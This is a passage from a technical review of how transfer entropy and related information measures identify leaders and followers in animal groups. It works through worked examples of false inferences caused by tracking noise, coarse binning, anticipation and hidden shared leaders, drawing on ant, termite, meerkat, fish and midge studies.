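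| Species | Behaviour | Guide to follower (bits) | Follower to guide (bits) | Sampling interval (s) | Target history (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T. rugatulus* (ant) | Turning | 0.149 | 0.037 | 1.50 | 9 |
| *T. rugatulus* (ant) | Pausing | 0.006 | 0.042 | 0.97 | 13 |
| *C. formosanus* (termite) | Turning | 0.206 | 0.009 | 0.37 | 2 |
| *C. formosanus* (termite) | Pausing | 0.030 | 0.006 | 0.17 | 1 |
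| *R. speratus* (termite) | Turning | 0.180 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 1 |
| *R. speratus* (termite) | Pausing | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.47 | 1 |

Transfer entropy between the partners' turns identified the guide as the leader in all three species. In ants, the 0.037 bits from follower to guide was no more than the researchers found after swapping partners between runs. Transfer entropy between their pauses again identified the guide as the leader in termites, but identified the follower in ants.

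The researchers explain the ant result by what the follower has to learn. A follower often breaks contact and wanders, perhaps memorising landmarks, and the guide waits until it feels the follower's touch again. They compare the touch to a listener's nod, or to the message a computer returns to confirm that data has arrived. The way the signals changed with distance fits this account. When the ants were within about two body lengths of each other, the guide's turns were the most informative signal, but when they were further apart, the follower's behaviour predicted the guide's pauses. There is also evidence that followers learn the way. *Differential response by tandem leaders and followers to landmark-rich and landmark-poor environments* cites work on a related ant in which former followers guided others along the route they had been shown.

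The ant analyses also went back 12 to 14 seconds, and the termite analyses less than one second. But the researchers chose these settings from 900 combinations for each species because they gave the largest net transfer entropy, and the interval for turning in ants was the longest they tried, so the true peak may be at a longer one. The termites walked in a small round dish, and the ants walked along a corridor with five barriers. An ant guide reached every bend first, which would exaggerate its influence on turning, but only slightly, because there were so few bends. The bends would not make the follower appear to control the pauses.

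Termite followers affect their guides, even though the transfer entropy from follower to guide is small. If an experimenter removes the follower, the guide stops and waits, as an ant guide does. In an ordinary run the termites seldom lose contact, so this response is rare and adds little to an average over 15 minutes.

### Meerkats at the front and at the back

*Dynamical coupling during collective animal motion* found influence in both directions among meerkats, although Roy and colleagues cited it in support of a leader at the back.

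It covered six foraging sessions of about 2 hours 40 minutes each. In each session, the dominant male and female of a group wore GPS tags that recorded their positions every second. The researchers calculated transfer entropy in short sliding windows, so that the leader could change during a session. They used one past state and averaged over delays of up to 60 seconds.

For each session, they called the animal with the greater average influence the driver. Its influence peaked when it was 15 to 20 m ahead of its partner and again when it was well behind. When the two were close together, the driver's influence was no higher than in artificial tracks with the same start and end points. When the driver was further ahead than 15 to 20 m, the roles reversed and it began responding to its partner, perhaps because a meerkat that gets too far from the others turns back.

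The main analysis measured influence over 15-second windows, which gave only 15 positions per animal. Influence was significant in 13% of these windows, compared with 5% expected by chance. With 5-second windows, the share was no higher than chance. Only two of the 9 to 14 meerkats in each group wore tags, and the researchers acknowledge that an untagged meerkat or an alarm call could have caused both to move.

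*Disentangling influence over group speed and direction reveals multiple patterns of influence* avoided much of this problem by tagging most of each group. It measured how often the group turned the way an individual had just been moving. The dominant female had the most influence over direction in four of the five groups. Time spent in front was significantly linked to influence over direction but not to influence over speed.

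Influence from behind is still plausible, because meerkats call constantly while foraging. *Group cohesion in foraging meerkats* describes an experiment in which two people playing recorded calls walked on opposite sides of a group. The group stretched out and was more likely to split, as meerkats followed the nearest loudspeaker. A meerkat at the back could draw others with its calls in the same way, but its GPS track would not show that the calls were responsible. None of these studies established which meerkats knew where food was, so they provide evidence about position and influence but not about knowledge.

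### When the measured leader does not know the way

If transfer entropy identifies an animal that doesn't know the way as the leader, either the calculation is wrong or that animal really is influencing an informed one. The ant result is convincing because the same recordings also test the method. Transfer entropy correctly identified the guide from turning, so a general fault, such as one ant being easier to track, is unlikely to explain the different result for pausing. The way guides respond when a follower is removed also shows directly that followers can stop them.

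The pigeon study has no such support for its small difference between naive and experienced birds. Researchers could first repeat the calculation with a shorter history, which would reduce the bias, and see whether the naive bird still appears to lead in the early generations. A better test would use the design of Watts and colleagues and fly the same pair from two sites, with each bird naive at one of them. If the same bird led at both sites, the cause would be something about that bird, such as its speed. If the naive bird led at both, ignorance would matter, though perhaps only because a bird flies less steadily over unfamiliar ground. Researchers could check whether that unsteadiness alone produces the result by simulating pairs that influence each other equally but in which one bird turns more erratically.

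Whether a guide counts as a leader can also depend on what its follower knows. For *Follower ants in a tandem pair are not always naïve*, researchers removed the guides from tandem runs of the sugar ant *Camponotus consobrinus*. Some followers returned to the nest or got lost, but others went on to the trees where the colony foraged, so they could reach the goal without a guide. Garland and colleagues reserve the term "target-driven leader" for an individual without which the group would not reach its target. A guide whose follower would have arrived anyway does not meet that definition, however well its turns predict the follower's.

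With ants, experimenters can even replace the guide. *Robotic communication with ants* describes using a robot to study tandem running in *Temnothorax*. Experimenters could test whether the pauses matter for learning the route, as the acknowledgement explanation implies, by having the robot keep walking when its follower drops back.

A comparison between species would require no intervention. *Functional and mechanistic diversity in ant tandem communication* (2023) reports that *Temnothorax* uses tandem runs to recruit ants that will recruit others, whereas *Diacamma* uses them mainly to move the passive majority of the colony. *Diacamma* guides know the new nest, according to Kaur, Joseph and colleagues (2017) in *Characterization of recruitment through tandem running in an Indian queenless ant*, but most of their followers will never have to lead anyone there. If followers control the pauses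 in order to learn the route, they should do so less in *Diacamma*. In work presented at a conference in March 2026, Doering, Gerardi and colleagues measured information flow in the tandem runs of 31 species of acorn ant, enough to look for the same pattern among close relatives.

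## How a follower can appear to lead in a pair

The naive pigeons and the bats at the back may really have influenced their partners more than their partners influenced them. But transfer entropy can give a false impression of influence even with only two animals and unlimited data. The causes are unequal tracking errors, coarse data, effects that depend on both animals at once, followers that anticipate their leader's movements, and leaders whose movements hardly vary.

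### Unequal tracking noise

Cameras and tags seldom track two animals equally well. One animal may be further from the lens or carry a worse GPS tag. If the leader has the noisier track, the follower can seem to lead.

In one example, a leader has two possible states and keeps its current state with probability 0.98 at each step. The follower copies the leader's state exactly, one step later. The tracking software always reads the follower correctly but misreads the leader 20% of the time.

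The first step in calculating the transfer entropy from follower to leader is to find how uncertain the leader's next reading is to a forecaster who knows only the leader's present reading. Exactly one of two successive readings is wrong 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The two readings differ if exactly one is wrong and the leader stayed the same, or if both are right or both wrong and the leader changed. The probability that they differ is 0.32 × 0.98 + 0.68 × 0.02 = 0.327, so the uncertainty is H(0.327) = 0.912 bits.

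A second forecaster also knows the follower's state, which is the leader's true state one step ago. The leader's present reading matches the follower's state 78.8% of the time. In those cases, the leader's next reading will differ from the follower's state with probability 0.215, which leaves 0.751 bits of uncertainty. In the other 21.2% of cases, the probability is 0.255 and the uncertainty is 0.820 bits. The weighted average is 0.765 bits, so the transfer entropy from follower to leader is 0.912 − 0.765 = 0.147 bits.

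The transfer entropy from leader to follower is much smaller, at 0.023 bits. The follower changes state only 2% of the time, so the uncertainty about its next state is only 0.141 bits before the leader's reading is taken into account. The reading reduces this only to 0.118 bits, because a reading that disagrees with the follower's state is twelve times as likely to be a misreading as a real change.

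The follower therefore appears to lead by 0.12 bits, although it has no influence on the leader. This is because the follower's track is a better record of where the leader has been than the leader's own track is.

| Readings | Leader to follower (bits) | Follower to leader (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Both perfect | 0.14 | 0 |
| Leader misread 2% of the time | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Leader misread 5% of the time | 0.07 | 0.11 |
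| Leader misread 20% of the time | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Both misread 20% of the time | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Krylov, Smirnov and Bezruchko (2019), in *The Influence of Observational Noise on the Effect of Spurious Coupling*, studied the same kind of error in coupled oscillators, using Granger causality. They found that typically only large noise makes a one-way influence look mutual. How much noise counts as large depends on how often the leader does something new. Here, misreading the leader 5% of the time is enough to make the follower appear to lead, because the leader changes only 2% of the time.

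In 2013, Smirnov calculated exact values of transfer entropy for simple benchmark systems. De Lellis and colleagues cite this work for the typical causes of false couplings, which are observation error, unrecorded parts of the driving system, and a sampling rate that is too low. *Spurious causalities due to low temporal resolution* (2012) also addresses the last of these. In all three cases the driver is observed imperfectly, and the false value can be much larger than the correct one. A longer recording would not help, because these values are exact.

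A longer target history helps only a little. The false value falls from 0.15 bits with one past reading of the leader to 0.11 with two and 0.08 with three, which is still more than three times the value in the correct direction. It never reaches zero, because the follower reveals the leader's last state more reliably than any number of unreliable readings do.

A better test is to add random errors to the cleaner track until both tracks have the same error rate. Researchers can estimate each animal's error rate beforehand by marking some frames by hand. In the example, where the leader is misread 20% of the time, misreading the follower equally often gives a transfer entropy of 0.053 bits from leader to follower and 0.041 bits the other way. The larger value is now in the correct direction, but the difference is so small that detecting it would take a long recording. Adding noise without first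 measuring the errors is uninformative, because enough added noise can make a real leader look like a follower if the leader's state tends to persist from one step to the next.

This test also assumes that the errors in the two tracks are independent, which may not be true when the animals are close together or the camera shakes. Correlated tracking noise was the suspected reason short sampling intervals gave the wrong leader in the experiment with the zebrafish and the replica on a preset path.

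### Memory and coarse bins

In *Modes of information flow in collective cohesion* (2021), Sattari, Basak and colleagues found a false influence in a simulation with no tracking errors. Two particles moved at constant speed in a square box. At each step, the follower turned towards a weighted average of the headings around it, with some random noise. The leader ignored the follower.

The researchers varied whether each particle's next heading depended on its own present heading. Transfer entropy from follower to leader was negligible when the leader's next heading did not depend on its present one, but positive when it did, which is the realistic case. Chance is unlikely to explain the positive value, because each run had two million steps, for which the chi-squared formula gives a bias of only about 0.00005 bits.

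The leader's history can't fully explain why a follower appears to lead. Sattari and colleagues attribute the effect to this history, which they say acts as a hidden variable that affects both particles. But in the two-state model of De Lellis and colleagues, the leader also has a memory and the follower also copies the leader, yet transfer entropy from follower to leader is exactly zero. The leader in that model is first-order, meaning that its next state depends only on its present state and new randomness, so the follower's older information about the leader doesn't help predict that next state.

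The leader in the simulation is first-order too, since its next heading is its present heading plus fresh noise. But the calculation sorted headings into six bins, each 60° wide. A leader in the bin from 0° to 60° could be heading at 1° or at 59°, and the difference matters a good deal for its next heading. The follower's heading gives some information about the leader's exact heading, because it reflects the leader's heading a moment ago.

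We can calculate the effect exactly in a smaller example, where a leader moves one place left or right at random around a ring of six positions and a follower copies its position one step later. If we record exact positions, transfer entropy from follower to leader is zero. If we record only which half of the ring each is in, the uncertainty about the leader's next half is H(1/3) = 0.918 bits, because the leader crosses into the other half with probability 1/3.

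If the follower is in the other half, the leader has just crossed, so it must be next to a boundary and has a 50% chance of crossing back. If the follower is in the same half, the leader's chance of crossing is only 25%. Knowing the follower's half reduces the average uncertainty about whether the leader will cross by 0.044 bits, to 0.874 bits. This reduction is the transfer entropy from follower to leader, and it is above zero even though the recording has no noise and the follower does not influence the leader.

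The leader's memory is necessary for the false value, as Sattari and colleagues say, but in their model it produces that value only because the bins hide part of the leader's present state.

They tested their explanation with a leader that kept its heading on every other step and took a random new one in between. When the follower also had no memory of its own, this removed the part of the transfer entropy that they attribute to the follower alone. But the test can't separate memory from binning, because the change removed the effects of both. Whenever this leader is about to keep its heading, it has just chosen that heading at random, so the follower's heading gives no information about where in its bin the leader's heading lies.

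In the ring example, coarse bins do not change which member of the pair appears to lead. Transfer entropy from leader to follower is 0.92 bits, about twenty times the false value from follower to leader, so the mistake would be to report one-way influence as mutual. The false value matters more when the correct one is small, or when researchers test each direction separately and treat any significant result as influence.

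One simple test is to use finer bins and see whether the value from the apparent influencer shrinks, although finer bins need more data. Another is to lengthen the target's history. In the ring example, adding the leader's previous half to its history removes the false value entirely, because the follower was supplying exactly that information. Estimators for continuous data avoid the bins but not the problem of short histories. *Exact computation of Transfer Entropy with Path Weight Sampling* (2024) compared common approximations with exact values and found significant systematic errors in all the approximations, including KSG and the use of a single past step.

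### Effects that depend on both animals

In the reversing example of James and colleagues, also called the exclusive-or example, transfer entropy is 1 bit although the source's signal alone predicts nothing. They point out that one can also say the target's own past supplies the missing bit once the source's signal is known. Both descriptions are correct, and the calculation provides no basis for choosing between them.

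Transfer entropy may be misread because people believe that conditioning on the target's past only subtracts that past's contribution. Conditioning does remove the information about the target's next state that the source's past and the target's past both provide, but it also adds information that the two provide only in combination.

Such a combination can produce a false influence, as in a simple two-state version of Sattari and colleagues' alternating leader. The leader keeps its state on even steps and picks its state by coin toss on odd ones, while the follower copies the leader's previous state. If the two are in different states, the leader must have just tossed its coin, so it will keep its state next. If they are in the same state, the leader may be about to toss. Comparing their states therefore helps predict which kind of step comes next, and transfer entropy from follower to leader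 is 0.12 bits. Many fish swim in bursts and then coast, so a follower's movements could similarly reveal the phase of the leader's cycle.

James, Masante Ayala and colleagues (2018), in *Modes of Information Flow*, proposed a cure, intrinsic mutual information. Take the target's present state and garble it by some random rule. Then measure how much the source reveals about the target's next state to somebody who knows only the garbled version. The intrinsic mutual information is the smallest value that any rule gives:

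intrinsic(X→Y) = minimum over all rules of I(X now; Y next | garbled Y now)

A rule that erases the target's state completely gives lagged mutual information, and a rule that leaves it unchanged gives transfer entropy, so the intrinsic value can never exceed either. The idea comes from cryptography, where it sets an upper limit on how much of a secret two parties can share while an eavesdropper listens, and here the target's present state takes the eavesdropper's place.

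Subtracting the intrinsic part from transfer entropy leaves the synergistic part, and subtracting it from lagged mutual information leaves the shared part. In the exclusive-or example, the whole bit of transfer entropy is synergistic. For the alternating leader, lagged mutual information from follower to leader is zero, so the intrinsic part is also zero and the false influence disappears.

Intrinsic transfer entropy can also remove real influence. Suppose A switches state whenever B is in state 1 and otherwise keeps its state, while B copies A's previous state half the time and otherwise tosses a coin. Transfer entropy is 1 bit from B to A and 0.19 bits from A to B, which suggests that B leads. Intrinsic transfer entropy is zero from B to A and 0.19 bits from A to B, which suggests that A leads. An experimenter who forced B into a different state would change A's next move every time, whereas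 forcing A would change B's next move only half the time. B is therefore the leader on the causal definition, and the intrinsic measure makes the follower, A, appear to lead.

De Lellis and colleagues object on statistical grounds. In the 95%/5% version of their model, the other measure had a high false detection rate, about 48% compared with 5% for transfer entropy. Both measures always detected the leader's real influence.

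The problem comes from the thresholds, which De Lellis and colleagues set at the value that only 5% of simulated pairs with no coupling exceeded. This was 0.0023 bits for transfer entropy and 0.00016 bits for intrinsic mutual information. The threshold for intrinsic mutual information is so low because uncoupled pairs share almost no history, so their lagged mutual information is tiny and limits the intrinsic value. Once the follower copies the leader, they share a history. Their lagged mutual information rises and no longer limits the intrinsic value, so chance errors in the estimate are often enough to push it above 0.00016 bits.

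They then repeated the test on moving particles, with 100 recordings of 2,000 steps for each setting. The leader tended to reverse its heading at every step, and the follower tended to keep its heading.

| Coupling | Heading bins | False influence found: transfer entropy | False influence found: intrinsic | Real influence missed: transfer entropy | Real influence missed: intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
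| 0.1 | 2 | 4% | 28% | 26% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 8% | 3% | 26% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 19% | 44% |
| 1 | 2 | 1% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 3 | 2% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Intrinsic mutual information gave fewer false detections in only one setting, with weak coupling and three bins, and there it missed twice as many real influences. With four bins neither measure gave a false detection, which suggests that much of the problem came from coarse data. The false value may still not have been zero, since a very small one would go unnoticed in recordings of 2,000 steps.

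In a 2026 revision of their paper, James and colleagues accept the result and suggest using transfer entropy to test whether there is an influence and the intrinsic measure to estimate how strong it is. They applied this approach to the daily rises and falls of the S&P 500 share index and 252 of its stocks from 2000 to 2008. They found a significant intrinsic flow from the index to 80 of the stocks, but none from any stock to the index.

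They describe the index as driving those stocks, but it is only a weighted average of share prices. Traders may react to it, but news that affected some share prices a day later than others would produce the same pattern. So intrinsic flow can appear from one series to another even when the first doesn't influence the second. Coarse bins can also cause this. In the version of Sattari and colleagues' simulation where only the leader had a memory, the intrinsic value from follower to leader was also positive.

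For a pair of animals, a more useful check is to compute lagged mutual information alongside transfer entropy. If transfer entropy is clearly larger, there is a joint effect, which researchers can investigate by dividing the recording by the phase of the apparent follower's movement, such as bursts and coasting, and repeating the calculation within each phase. For the alternating leader, the false 0.12 bits disappear when odd and even steps are analysed separately. In the exclusive-or example, dividing by the target's state shows a real response, in which the source's signal sends the target one way or the other depending on where the target started.

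### A follower that acts first

A follower that can predict its leader may act before the leader does. For example, a dog that knows the route of its daily walk often turns the corner ahead of its owner. Methods that rely on who moves first will then identify the dog as the leader.

*Detection of Anticipatory Dynamics between a Pair of Zebrafish* looked for this effect in fish. Two fish swam freely for 500 seconds in a tank with two parallel channels, separated by an opaque wall with a door in it. They were nearly always in the same channel, because when one went through the door the other soon followed. The researchers treated the fish that usually went through first as the decision-maker. They used lagged mutual information to see which fish moved first along the length of the channels.

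In 12 of 16 recordings, the fish that went through the door first was also ahead along the channel. In the other four, the fish that followed through the door was ahead along the channel by 0.47 to 0.63 seconds. The researchers regard these as possible cases of anticipation. Granger causality, transfer entropy and a third method, which estimates the rate of information flow from covariances, all tended to identify the fish that moved first along the channel as the leader. If the other fish was actually leading in those four recordings, all three methods were wrong.

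The fish that goes through the door first may not be the one that leads along the channel, because these are different decisions. Each fish may have led in one of them, just as a replica that copied a zebrafish only in depth still led it across the tank. Transfer entropy would then have been right about the channel. Each of the four pairs also had a second recording, in which one fish led both through the door and along the channel. Two of the four conflicting recordings also had the weakest links between fish of all 16, with peaks only 9% as high as when a fish is compared with itself, and the position of such a low peak is less reliable. The researchers say that their assumption about the door needs testing.

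Their simulation is better evidence, since there the direction of influence is known. A smoothly varying random signal, S, drives a response, Z, according to

rate of change of Z = −αZ + k × (S − Z one second earlier)

with α = 20 and k = 5 per second. The delayed term makes Z run slightly ahead of S. This is possible only because S is smooth, so that its recent course says something about where it is going. All three methods gave Z as the source. (One sentence of the paper has the two transfer entropies the other way round, but its figure caption and its conclusion agree.)

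In theory, transfer entropy should not produce this error. All of Z's information comes from S, so Z could not improve a forecast that already used the whole, exact past of S. The calculation fails because it includes only a few steps of S, each a hundredth of a second long and sorted into 16 bins, while Z responds to a much longer stretch. An anticipating follower therefore carries information about the leader's past that the analysis has left out. The follower in the short-history example gave a false 0.53 bits for the same reason.

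Better data sometimes helps. The zebrafish paper cites a simulation by Hahs and Pethel in which transfer entropy found the correct direction of an anticipatory coupling only when the resolution was high enough. In the paper's own simulation, the direction depended on the history length when at least 64 bins were used. This dependence disappeared in a longer run, so it may have been a bias from too little data. For the real fish, the researchers judged that they needed at least five past steps but that their recordings were too short for more than four.

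In *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings*, Sun and Bollt (2015) also include anticipation among the situations where transfer entropy is misleading. Their remedy, causation entropy, is a form of conditional transfer entropy and requires choosing suitable variables to condition on.

A more direct test is to check which one moves first when the leader is unpredictable. A follower cannot anticipate the leader's random turns, so the leader should move first again. Experimenters could have a replica alternate between a regular path and a random one. If the fish moves first on the regular path but second on the random one, it is anticipating the replica. In recordings of live animals, researchers could compare long smooth stretches with sudden turns, as long as they identify the turns without reference to what the partner did.

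### A leader that never varies

As the two-state model showed, transfer entropy from a leader that never changes state is zero, even if the leader fully controls the follower. An inequality gives the general limit, for one past state of each:

TE(X→Y) ≤ H(X now | Y now)

Transfer entropy from the source to the target cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains about the source once the target's present state is known. This limit is zero if the source never changes, or if it changes constantly but the target always matches it.

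James and colleagues showed the second case with two coupled tent maps, simple rules that each produce an erratic series of numbers between 0 and 1. They let the first map influence the second and gradually strengthened the coupling. Above a strength of about 0.43, the two series became identical and transfer entropy from the first to the second fell to zero, even though the second depended on the first more strongly than it had at weaker couplings. The decline can begin before the match is perfect. In the 95%/5% version of the two-state model, transfer entropy from leader to follower is 0.34 bits at a coupling of 0.8 and 0.29 bits at a coupling of 1.

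When Sattari and colleagues gave the leader in their simulations four times the weight of a follower but set the noise to zero, the particles soon moved in parallel, and transfer entropy became negligible in both directions.

If the leader's behavior never varies, transfer entropy is zero in both directions, so neither member of the pair appears to lead. The follower appears to lead when the leader responds to it in some small way that does vary. Suppose a guide walks north with a companion who strays at random on one step in ten, and the guide pauses on the step after each stray. The companion's straying predicts the guide's pauses perfectly, so transfer entropy from companion to guide is H(0.1) = 0.47 bits. Transfer entropy from guide to companion is zero, because the guide's heading never changes and the pauses don't help predict when the companion will stray. An analyst would conclude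 that the companion leads, though it is going north only because the guide is.

The ant study came close to this situation. The followers' behaviour predicted when the guides paused, and the guides were identifiable as leaders from their turns. If the guides had walked in a straight line, there would have been no turns to analyse.

Researchers should therefore compute H(X now | Y now) with each animal in turn as the source, X, before comparing the two directions. If it is close to zero for one of them, a low transfer entropy from that animal is not evidence that the animal has little influence.

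If the leader changes state occasionally, local transfer entropy can show influence that is barely visible in the average. Suppose the leader switches state once in a thousand steps and the follower always copies it. The average transfer entropy is only 0.011 bits. But when the follower copies a switch, a forecaster who knows only the follower's past gives that move a probability of 0.001, while one who also knows the leader's state gives it a probability of 1, so the local value is about 10 bits. Researchers can't estimate the probabilities well from a few such moments, but they can use them to choose which parts of the recording to examine.

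If the leader's behavior never changes during a recording, no calculation on that recording can reveal its influence. An experimenter has to change that behavior, as in the measure of causal effect that Lizier and Prokopenko compare with transfer entropy. For example, the experimenter could ask the guide to turn east and see whether the companion turns too.

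## Groups of three or more, and leaders that change

Two animals in a group can move alike because both follow a third, even if neither influences the other. *Decoding collective communications using information theory tools*, a 2020 review, gives the example of two birds behind the same leader and suggests using transfer entropy to tell such a match from real influence. If the two followers are equally quick and accurate, the net transfer entropy between them is zero, as it should be, but if one is quicker, it can seem to lead the slower one.

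### A shared leader and a chain

Suppose a leader picks one of two states by coin toss at every step. A quick follower copies the leader's state one step later and a slow follower copies it two steps later, each with 90% accuracy. The followers ignore each other.

The quick follower's present state and the slow follower's next state are then copies of the same toss. They match if both copies are right (0.9 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1), which happens 82% of the time. The slow follower's own past doesn't help predict its next state, so the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. Knowing the quick follower's state reduces it to H(0.18) = 0.68 bits. Transfer entropy is therefore 0.32 bits from the quick follower to the slow one and zero in the other direction. An analyst who had recorded only the two followers would conclude that the quick one leads.

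If the recording also includes the leader, conditional transfer entropy can correct the mistake by giving both forecasters the leader's state from one step before the present, which the slow follower is about to copy. The quick follower's copy then adds no information, and the value drops to zero. If the forecasters get the leader's present state instead, the value stays at 0.32 bits, because the slow follower won't copy that toss until two steps from now.

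A chain looks much the same. Suppose the quick follower copies the leader as before, but the slow follower copies the quick one a step later, again with 90% accuracy. The table uses a two-step delay from the leader to the slow follower and a one-step delay for the other links.

| Transfer entropy (bits) | Shared leader | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Leader to quick follower | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Leader to slow follower | 0.53 | 0.32 |
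| Quick follower to slow follower | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Leader to slow follower, given the quick follower | 0.21 | 0 |
| Quick follower to slow follower, given the leader | 0 | 0.21 |

In both arrangements, all three pairs have positive values, and only the zeros in the last two rows show which direct link is missing.

The 0.32 bits in the chain still reflect a real influence, because forcing the leader into a different state would change what the slow follower does, though only through the quick follower. Conditioning on the quick follower removes this influence, which is appropriate for mapping who watches whom but not for determining who steers the group. *Speed, slope, and synchrony* calculated transfer entropy from each search team's elected leader to each follower separately, so its values include any influence that passed through a teammate.

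Getting the delay right matters more in a group than in a pair because each link may have a different delay. *Measuring Information-Transfer Delays* (Wibral, Pampu and colleagues, 2013) extends transfer entropy to estimate the delay of a link. In simulations, the extended measure could also detect feedback loops and several delays at once.

Conditioning also requires a good recording of the leader. If the tracking software misreads the leader 10% of the time, conditioning on the software's readings at the right delay still leaves 0.09 of the 0.32 bits of false transfer entropy. Conditioning is impossible if nobody recorded the leader, as may have happened with the untagged meerkats.

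### Deciding what to condition on

The obvious precaution is to condition on every other member of the group, but as the group grows, there are soon too few data to do this reliably. With three bins per animal and one past state each, a pair on its own requires estimating probabilities for 27 combinations of states. A group of five requires 729, and a group of ten requires 177,147. With 10,000 samples, the chi-squared formula gives a bias of 0.001 bits for a pair on its own and 0.023 bits for a pair in a group of five.

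Conditioning on everyone can also hide a real leader. If two leaders always move together, each adds nothing once the other's state is known, so both have a conditional transfer entropy of zero to a follower that copies them. Conditioning can also reveal influence that pairwise transfer entropy misses. In a group version of the exclusive-or example, two neighbours of a fish each choose a direction by coin toss, and the fish's direction depends on whether they have just made the same choice. The transfer entropy from either neighbour to the fish is zero, but it is 1 bit when conditioned on the other neighbour.

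Partial information decomposition tries to separate these cases. It divides the information that two sources give about a target into what both provide, what only one provides, and what they provide only in combination. With a shared leader, all of the quick follower's 0.32 bits would be shared with the leader, which would provide another 0.21 bits alone. Researchers have not agreed on how to define the shared part, and different definitions can divide the same data differently. *Quantifying Influence and Information Transfer in a Modified Vicsek Model* tried several definitions in a simulated flock, including one that compares how much each source reveals about a particular outcome and one that compares changes in how surprising the outcome is.

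Causation entropy, which Sun and Bollt proposed, leaves open what to condition on. For a source X, a target Y and any set S of individuals, it is

C(X→Y | S) = H(Y next | S now) − H(Y next | S now, X now)

Causation entropy is the same as ordinary transfer entropy if the conditioning set S contains only the target. S can also include other members of the group, or leave the target out. Sun and Bollt tested the measure on small networks of coupled oscillators. In a chain from Z to Y to X, transfer entropy from Z to X was positive, but causation entropy from Z to X given X and Y was close to zero.

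They also found that transfer entropy can indicate an influence where there is none, not even an indirect one, when an individual's next state depends almost entirely on its neighbours and hardly at all on itself. In a two-state version, two fish copy each other with 90% accuracy, and a third copies the first with the same accuracy while nobody copies the third. The present states of the second and third fish are both copies of the first fish's previous state, and the first fish is about to copy the second. The third fish's state therefore helps to predict the first fish's next state, which gives a transfer entropy of 0.20 bits from the third to the first. Conditioning on the second fish reduces this to zero.

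To keep the set S small, researchers can build it up in steps. For each target, the procedure known as optimal causation entropy works as follows:

1. Start with an empty set, or with the target's own past.
2. Find the individual that most improves the forecast, given those already in the set, and add it if a shuffled control shows that the improvement is significant.
3. Repeat until nobody else adds anything significant.
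4. Go through the set again and remove anyone who no longer adds anything, given the rest.

The last step is necessary because an intermediary may join the set after the individual it copies. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) proves that, for a class of network processes, this kind of analysis finds all the direct links and no others. The proof assumes the true probabilities are known, but a real recording gives only estimates of them. If two leaders move identically, the procedure keeps whichever it adds first.

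### Midges that respond to distant neighbours

Lord, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Inference of Causal Information Flow in Collective Animal Behavior*, applied the procedure to swarms of the midge *Chironomus riparius*. The males swarm to mate, and the swarms look so disordered that an observer can't see which midge is responding to which. The researchers kept a colony in a 91 cm cube with a square of black cloth on the floor, over which the midges gathered. Three cameras recorded 126 swarming events at 100 frames a second in near-infrared light, which the midges cannot see.

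They analysed acceleration in three dimensions, because it depended less on its own past than position or velocity did. A midge usually flies straight for up to a tenth of a second before it suddenly accelerates, so they chose a delay of 0.05 seconds. They always included the target's own present acceleration in the set. They analysed one second at a time because they expected the links to change.

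On average, each midge responded to two or three others, whatever the size of the swarm. In more than 95% of cases, no midge responded to more than five. In one swarm of five, every other midge responded to midge 4, but about a third of a second later midge 1 had the most influence.

The midges that influenced a given midge were often not the ones closest to it. This would be an important result, because many models of flocks and swarms assume that animals respond to those nearby. To allow for errors, Lord and colleagues checked that the distances were still larger than expected if midges followed their nearest neighbour 80% of the time and a random midge otherwise. But if far more than 20% of the links were false, the errors could also explain these distances, since false links would connect midges at random.

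Some of the links may well be false, because each one-second window had only 100 samples. Each sample for one source and one target contains nine numbers, and every midge added to the set brings three more. The limit of two or three neighbours may therefore reflect a shortage of data rather than how many others a midge can attend to. The shuffled control also destroyed the rhythm of the source, which makes a coincidence more likely to look significant. Lord and colleagues found that most links persisted from one window to the next, but those windows overlapped and so shared much of their data. Running the method on simulated swarms with known links, cut into windows of 100 samples, would show how many of the links it finds are real.

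### Hidden leaders that receive less

*Information Transfer in Swarms with Leaders* (Sun, Rossi and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulated swarm in which 15% of the members were leaders. Every member moved away from neighbours that were too close, aligned with those at a middle distance and approached those further away. Leaders also steered to the right, most strongly where the swarm was sparse. The other members could not identify the leaders and responded to them as they did to anyone else. The members started in a regular pattern with random headings and gradually formed a disc that moved together.

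Sun and colleagues found that receiving less information was a better sign of a leader than sending more. While the swarm organised itself, average conditional transfer entropy to leaders was markedly lower than to followers, even though nobody could pick out the leaders by eye. A leader's next turn depends partly on a goal that its neighbours do not reveal, so their movements predict it less well than they predict a follower's. Followers respond to a leader's movements just as they do to anyone else's, so there is no reason to expect a leader's movements to predict their turns much better.

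This is not yet a way to find unknown leaders. Sun and colleagues estimated the probabilities for leaders and followers separately, so they had to know the roles beforehand. Without that knowledge, an analyst could estimate separate probabilities for each individual, but this would take far more data per animal.

Low reception suggests that an individual moves independently, but not that it influences the others. A sick fish that ignores the school would also receive little information. In the simulation, the leaders steered the swarm because the others stayed with them. For real animals, researchers would have to check separately whether the group follows the independent individual.

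### Leaving out distant pairs and combining measures

Another approach is to try to make the pairwise calculation more accurate. Basak, Sattari and colleagues (2020), in *An information-theoretic approach to infer the underlying interaction domain among elements*, leave out the moments when two animals are too far apart to affect each other. Their simplest model shows why this helps. At each moment the leader tosses a coin. The follower copies the result if it is within a certain distance of the leader, and otherwise tosses its own coin. All distances are equally likely. If the analysis includes only moments when the two are within that distance, transfer entropy is 1 bit. If it includes moments when they are up to twice as far apart, the follower is copying only half the time, and transfer entropy falls to 0.19 bits.

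They then simulated groups of moving particles with one leader. When its neighbours averaged the headings around them, they gave the leader's heading only 5% more weight than a follower's. They scored each particle by its average net transfer entropy to all the others. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen leader scores higher than a randomly chosen follower. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column follows from the AUC and the number of followers.

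| Particles in the group | Best AUC | Followers expected to score above the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.963 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.915 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 0.867 | 1.9 |

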